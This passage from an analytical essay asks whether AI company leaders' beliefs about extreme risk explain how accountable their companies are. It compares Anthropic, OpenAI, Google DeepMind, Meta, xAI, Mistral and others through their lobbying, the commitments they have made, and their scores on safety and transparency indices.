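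Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic also has good reason to want a judge involved, since the Commerce Department had shut down its models within hours, on evidence that the government kept secret. A court is as much an accountability forum as an agency is. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the shutdown shaped the draft too much, leaving Anthropic more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

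Anthropic lost nothing but reputation by proposing the bill, and passing it would protect the company from stricter laws. The draft also fits the company's earlier choices on SB 1047, SB 53 and its own scaling policy, where Anthropic accepted that outsiders could question it but resisted or left out any power for them to stop it before harm occurred. The draft includes such a power but makes it very hard to use.

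A spokesperson initially called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Cimino explained that the ideas in Amodei's September essay on slowing down were too new to include.

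On December 7 Amodei said that he had not read the draft, and that his team had gone beyond its task after some congressional offices asked for legislative wording, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He had an obvious reason to distance himself from the draft by then. But if his account is true, his vision of the future can't have shaped the details directly. His staff wrote a bill that protected the company without his asking for it, as the position explanation would predict. The revised draft should better show what Amodei himself will accept, especially on whether regulators may set standards and whether a court must weigh the danger of leaving a model in use.

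## Comparing companies whose leaders expect different futures

So much changed at once at OpenAI and Anthropic that we can't isolate the effect of leaders' beliefs from either company's history. Comparing several companies at the same moment may make that effect easier to see. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind fears superintelligence, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spent years dismissing such fears. If those visions affect how companies behave, Google DeepMind and Meta should treat regulators differently.

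### Most technology chiefs play extinction down

Comparing company leaders can also test the idea that the industry sells AI by frightening people. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (December 2024) that nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. He argued that if talk of extinction served these companies' interests, their leaders should have been spreading it. Only Musk among them explicitly called AI an existential risk. Tim Cook of Apple avoided the question, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped".

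Lovely also noticed that the leaders who did warn of extinction sounded more cheerful as their companies grew. When an interviewer asked Amodei in November 2024 for his estimate of the chance of doom, he replied that he had never liked the term, and that ways of measuring risk should be "minimally disruptive" to economic progress. He had given an estimate a year earlier. Lovely thinks that investors, lawyers and the threat of regulation push executives to sound calm.

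This is good evidence against the idea that fear is the whole industry's strategy, but weaker evidence that nobody uses fear strategically, because companies can profit from different stories. One of Lovely's readers made this objection, citing Microsoft. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, argued for leaving open-source AI unregulated, while Microsoft's partner OpenAI argued that the most powerful models should not be open, and Microsoft stood to gain from both arguments. A start-up that needs billions from investors might also benefit more from making its technology sound awe-inspiring than Apple would, since Apple mostly needs to sell phones.

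Leaders can also have strategic reasons to appear calm about AI. Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to stop talking about the dangers of superintelligence. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely quotes, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. He and his researchers also gave Musk technical reasons for doubting the danger, so Zuckerberg may well have believed what was convenient for him.

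Some of the calm executives were also less dismissive than Lovely's summary suggests. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, and Sundar Pichai of Google told CBS that humanity could lose control of the technology. Since then, Altman, Musk and Hassabis have supported slowing down. Fear is now common among the leaders of the top American AI developers, though Lovely's point still applies to most of the companies that sell them chips and computing power.

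### Google DeepMind

Hassabis and his co-founders refused to sell DeepMind without a guarantee that an independent ethics board would oversee any AGI it built. Metz writes that Zuckerberg balked at the condition. Google accepted it and bought DeepMind in January 2014. The board reportedly met only once, and Google never published a list of its members.

DeepMind's founders then spent years seeking more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks. Their persistence suggests that they believed their forecast. It is weaker evidence that they wanted to be accountable to anyone, since independence would have given them more power.

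Hassabis has since asked for oversight of everyone developing AI. In February 2025 he proposed an international research centre modelled on CERN, inspectors like those who monitor nuclear plants, and a body like the United Nations to decide how to use AGI.

Google has meanwhile opposed most of the AI safety laws that American states have proposed, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. Google argued against California's SB 1047, and trade groups with ties to it opposed the later California law, New York's law and an Illinois bill, SB 315, that requires independent audits. One of the index's reviewers called the company "largely uncooperative on policy", although Google signed the European Union's code of practice.

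Pichai runs Google, and Hassabis runs one of its divisions. Pichai told a summit in Paris in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. So Hassabis could be sincere even though Google's lobbying doesn't match his speeches. The gap suggests that a division head's vision may have little effect on a large company, as the position explanation would predict.

Hassabis has also defended some of Google's retreats. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. He co-signed the announcement, in which he and his co-signatory argued that democracies should lead in AI. This is close to the argument from the rival state. Twelve years after the founders demanded an ethics board, the index's reviewers still could not tell which body inside the company could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

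### Meta

In 2016 an interviewer asked Zuckerberg whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". He compared people who feared it to people in the 1800s who worried about plane crashes before anyone had built a plane. He also argued that AI would save lives by preventing car accidents and helping doctors, so blocking it was one of the worst things anyone could do for the world. By 2024 he was more careful, and said only that nothing the industry would build in the next year came close to posing an existential risk.

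Meta's conduct fits this vision. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Later that summer it set up political committees to support state politicians who favour light regulation, and it has given the committees tens of millions of dollars. It has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

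But Meta's interests would lead it to behave the same way. For years it let anyone download its models, so rules that hold developers responsible for what other people do with their models threatened it more than most companies. Not all AI money goes to opponents of regulation, either. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign funds.

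Meta also allows a rare comparison of one company before and after its vision changed. In June 2025 Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang to lead its work on superintelligence. Wang had recently co-written a paper warning that such systems could help rogue actors to engineer bioweapons. Meta has since published a fuller safety framework, which covers more catastrophic risks, and has risen from sixth to fourth in the Safety Index.

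The conviction explanation predicts this improvement, but it could have had other causes. California and the EU had begun to require large developers to document how they manage extreme risks, so Meta needed a better framework whatever Wang believed. Meta refused to sign the EU code only weeks after he arrived, and in 2026 a trade group it belongs to opposed the Illinois bill.

### xAI

Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014 and asked for regulatory oversight. In 2026 he told the jury in his lawsuit against OpenAI that AI could kill everyone. He has sometimes acted accordingly, as when he supported SB 1047 in 2024 although it would have applied to xAI. When the EU published its code of practice, xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Someone who thought extinction was the main reason to regulate AI might well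 make those choices.

Musk has cooperated less with regulators concerned with more ordinary harms. xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data centre for months without permits, arguing that temporary turbines did not need them. In January 2026 people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of women and children. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship, though xAI restricted the feature within days.

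Musk's fear of extinction does not seem to have made xAI take extreme risks seriously. The reviewers gave the company an F for existential safety. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure that linked a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model. For the first time, xAI also did not answer the institute's survey.

Unlike Hassabis, Musk controls his own company, so he has no parent company to blame. He may believe his warnings less than he says. Or he may believe them and think the main safeguard is for him to win the AI race, which is the argument from the careful builder, though his company shows little of the care it relies on. Either way, a leader's fear of extinction is a poor guide to whether his company will let outsiders check its work.

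### Microsoft and Nvidia

Nadella told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". He hoped it would bring abundance to places that the industrial revolution had reached late, including the part of the world where he grew up. Yet his company's position on regulation that year was much like OpenAI's. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a licensing agency for the most capable models. Lovely cites an investigation that found Microsoft had influenced an unsuccessful campaign to exempt models like ChatGPT from the EU's AI Act.

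Altman was then warning about extinction and Nadella was not, but OpenAI and Microsoft both asked for strict rules on future models and lighter rules on current products. This suggests that a company's position in the industry explains its attitude to public accountability better than its leader's vision of the future does. But the two companies were not independent, because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and sold OpenAI's models.

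Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in 2023 that he had never worried about AI, which he called "no different than how microwaves work". Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so a pause in AI development would hurt its sales whichever developer was ahead. It has fought limits on exporting chips to China harder than any other rules. Huang's calm fits both his interests and his stated beliefs, so his conduct doesn't show which of them guides him.

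### Developers in China and France

In China, the state decides much of what a company must answer for, whatever its leader believes. Binding rules require developers to register their algorithms, assess security before releasing a service and label content made with AI. Companies that break them may be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, or lose their licences. The state is therefore a forum that can impose severe consequences, though no binding national rule yet deals explicitly with the extreme risks of advanced AI.

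Leaders in China are also less free to speak. Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public, and we can't infer from his silence that he thinks AI is safe.

Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, went further in October 2025, when he signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and there is "strong public buy-in". No chief executive of the other eight companies in the Safety Index signed it. Taken literally, the statement would give the public a veto over superintelligence, which is more than Amodei, Altman or Hassabis has offered. But Z.ai has not published the safety framework it promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Its strategy for existential safety is to defer to the government, an approach that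 a reviewer called "complete passivity".

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, said in 2024 that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" and that, as a strong atheist, he did not believe in AGI. If belief in a coming superintelligence were the main reason that AI companies avoid accountability, Mistral should do fairly well, but the reviewers ranked it last. On the other hand, Mistral signed the EU code that Meta refused to sign, and Mensch has called European regulation workable. The reviewers penalised Mistral for publishing no safety framework, but someone who does not believe in AGI would see little reason to write one.

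### What the scores measure

Three studies quantify companies' conduct. For the Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3) in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral observer, since it says it publishes the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, and another, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. The reviewers relied mainly on what companies disclose, so they could not always tell whether a company that disclosed little was also doing little.

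The comparison may also be partly circular, because companies score higher on one indicator if their leaders warn about catastrophe and on another if their leaders endorse a ban on superintelligence. But these are only two of the ten indicators in one of the six areas. If every indicator had equal weight, moving from F to A+ on both would add 0.14 points to a company's overall score (4.3 ÷ 30). The area on existential safety also favours companies that take extreme risks seriously. If we leave out both areas and average the grades in the other four, the only companies that change places are Z.ai and Alibaba, which were almost tied.

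*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main foundation model, a large model on which people build many products. The indicators cover the data and computing power used to build the model, its abilities and risks, and how people use it. A company earns a point for disclosing information even if the information reflects badly on it. In Bovens's terms, the index measures a precondition of accountability.

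Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted reports on themselves, while the researchers compiled the reports on Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. Submitting their own reports probably helped Google, OpenAI and Meta, because they could disclose new information to earn points.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept eight promises they made to the Biden administration. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays people who report flaws in its AI systems. They counted only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30, or 83.3%.

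Small differences in these percentages mean little. Two researchers scored every answer separately and initially disagreed on 117 of 480, about seven per company, before the team settled on a score. OpenAI and Anthropic differ by only one question. Some points were also too easy to get. Companies that make no images or audio got credit for labelling them, and Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though its encryption prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

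The transparency index and the White House study are not fully independent, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both. Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the transparency scores.

### Vision set against score

A dash in the table means that the researchers did not score the company.

| Company | Leader's public view of extreme risk | Safety Index, 2026 (out of 4.3) | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | White House promises, to end of 2024 |
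|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei: about a 25% chance of catastrophe, with huge benefits otherwise | 2.66 | 46 | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | Altman: feared extinction early, then grew more optimistic | 2.28 | 35 | 83.3% |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis: grave danger that needs international oversight | 2.01 | 41 (Google) | 76.7% (Google) |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: long dismissive, more careful lately | 1.32 | 31 | 66.7% |
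| Z.ai | Zhang: no superintelligence without proof of safety and public support | 0.88 | – | – |
| Alibaba | Rarely discusses it | 0.87 | 26 | – |
| xAI | Musk: perhaps a 10–20% chance that AI ends humanity | 0.65 | 14 | – |
| DeepSeek | Liang: almost silent | 0.47 | 32 | – |
| Mistral | Mensch: a distraction | 0.33 | 18 | – |
| Microsoft | Nadella: not worried | – | – | 73.3% |
| Nvidia | Huang: never worried | – | – | 50.0% |

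Leaders who fear AI appear at first to run the more accountable companies, though Bucar's critics of the industry might expect the opposite. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the Safety Index, and Mistral, whose leader considers such fears a distraction, comes last.

Musk and Zhang do not fit the pattern, since both have warned of extreme risks but run companies with poor grades. Nor does Microsoft, which kept 22 out of 30 promises to the White House, only one fewer than Google, although Nadella was not worried.

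If we count Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Zhang as leaders who warn, their companies average 1.70 on the Safety Index and the other four average 0.75. Of the 126 ways to choose five of the nine companies, 7 give a gap at least that large, so choosing five at random would produce such a gap about 6% of the time.

But Altman is hard to classify, because he sounded cheerful for much of 2024 and 2025. If we move him to the other group, the gap falls to 0.50, and a random grouping would produce a gap at least that large about 21% of the time. The pattern depends too much on how we classify one man to be a sound basis for a theory.

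### What so few companies cannot settle

Even if the pattern were firmer, vision might not explain it, because these companies differ in many other ways. Anthropic, for example, sells mostly to businesses, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that such companies are much more transparent. The four companies that sell to businesses scored about five times as many points as the others on how they built their models. Business customers often need to know what they are buying, so a company might disclose more to win them even if its leader had no vision of the future.

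Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency now depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. This only partly counts against the position explanation, because companies with different customers have different incentives. A company can also prioritise transparency without a vision of superintelligence. IBM was the most transparent company in the index, with 95 points, and its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, has said there is no more than a 1% chance that today's technology will lead to AGI.

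Wang and colleagues also found that the six companies that kept the most promises were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes advice on safety. Membership may have helped them keep their promises, or companies that already took safety seriously may have been more likely to join. Nadella, Zuckerberg, Amodei and Altman all led member companies, though they expect different futures.

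Ownership fits the American results better than vision does. Meta and xAI, the two lowest-scoring American-owned companies in the Safety Index, each have a founder who controls most of the votes. No single person does at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. This is only weak evidence that leaders whom nobody can overrule run less accountable companies, because there are just ten ways to choose two companies out of five. Anyone who tries ten unrelated traits should expect about one to pick out the bottom two by luck.

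Proposed laws allow a fairer comparison, because every company faces the same text. Musk supported SB 1047 and Anthropic did so hesitantly, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Fear of extinction might explain Musk's position but not the difference between Amodei and Altman, who both feared it. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, while a trade group that represents Google and Meta opposed it. Hassabis and Zuckerberg have very different visions, yet the trade group took one position on behalf of Google and Meta. This split is between AI start-ups and large companies with other businesses to protect, although a trade group may not speak for every member on every bill.

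Companies with different visions have also retreated from similar safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The reviewers thought some had done so because their rivals might not pause. Competition is a simpler explanation than four separate changes of belief.

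A company's staff could also influence its leader. A company with many safety researchers will probably publish more about safety, and its chief executive has to sound worried enough to keep them. The study that linked employees' political donations to their companies' social responsibility makes this plausible. Amodei's fear predates Anthropic, but the people he hired may now do as much as he does to maintain its grades.

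A better test would follow one company as its leader changed while its owners, products and competitors stayed much the same. The nearest case here is Meta after Wang's arrival, but Zuckerberg still controls the company, and new laws took effect at the same time. If Hassabis left Google DeepMind, or someone who did not share Musk's fears took over xAI, researchers could compare the company's lobbying and its treatment of outside testers before and after the change. They would still need to study several such changes at different companies, because a new chief executive usually brings a new strategy as well as a new vision.
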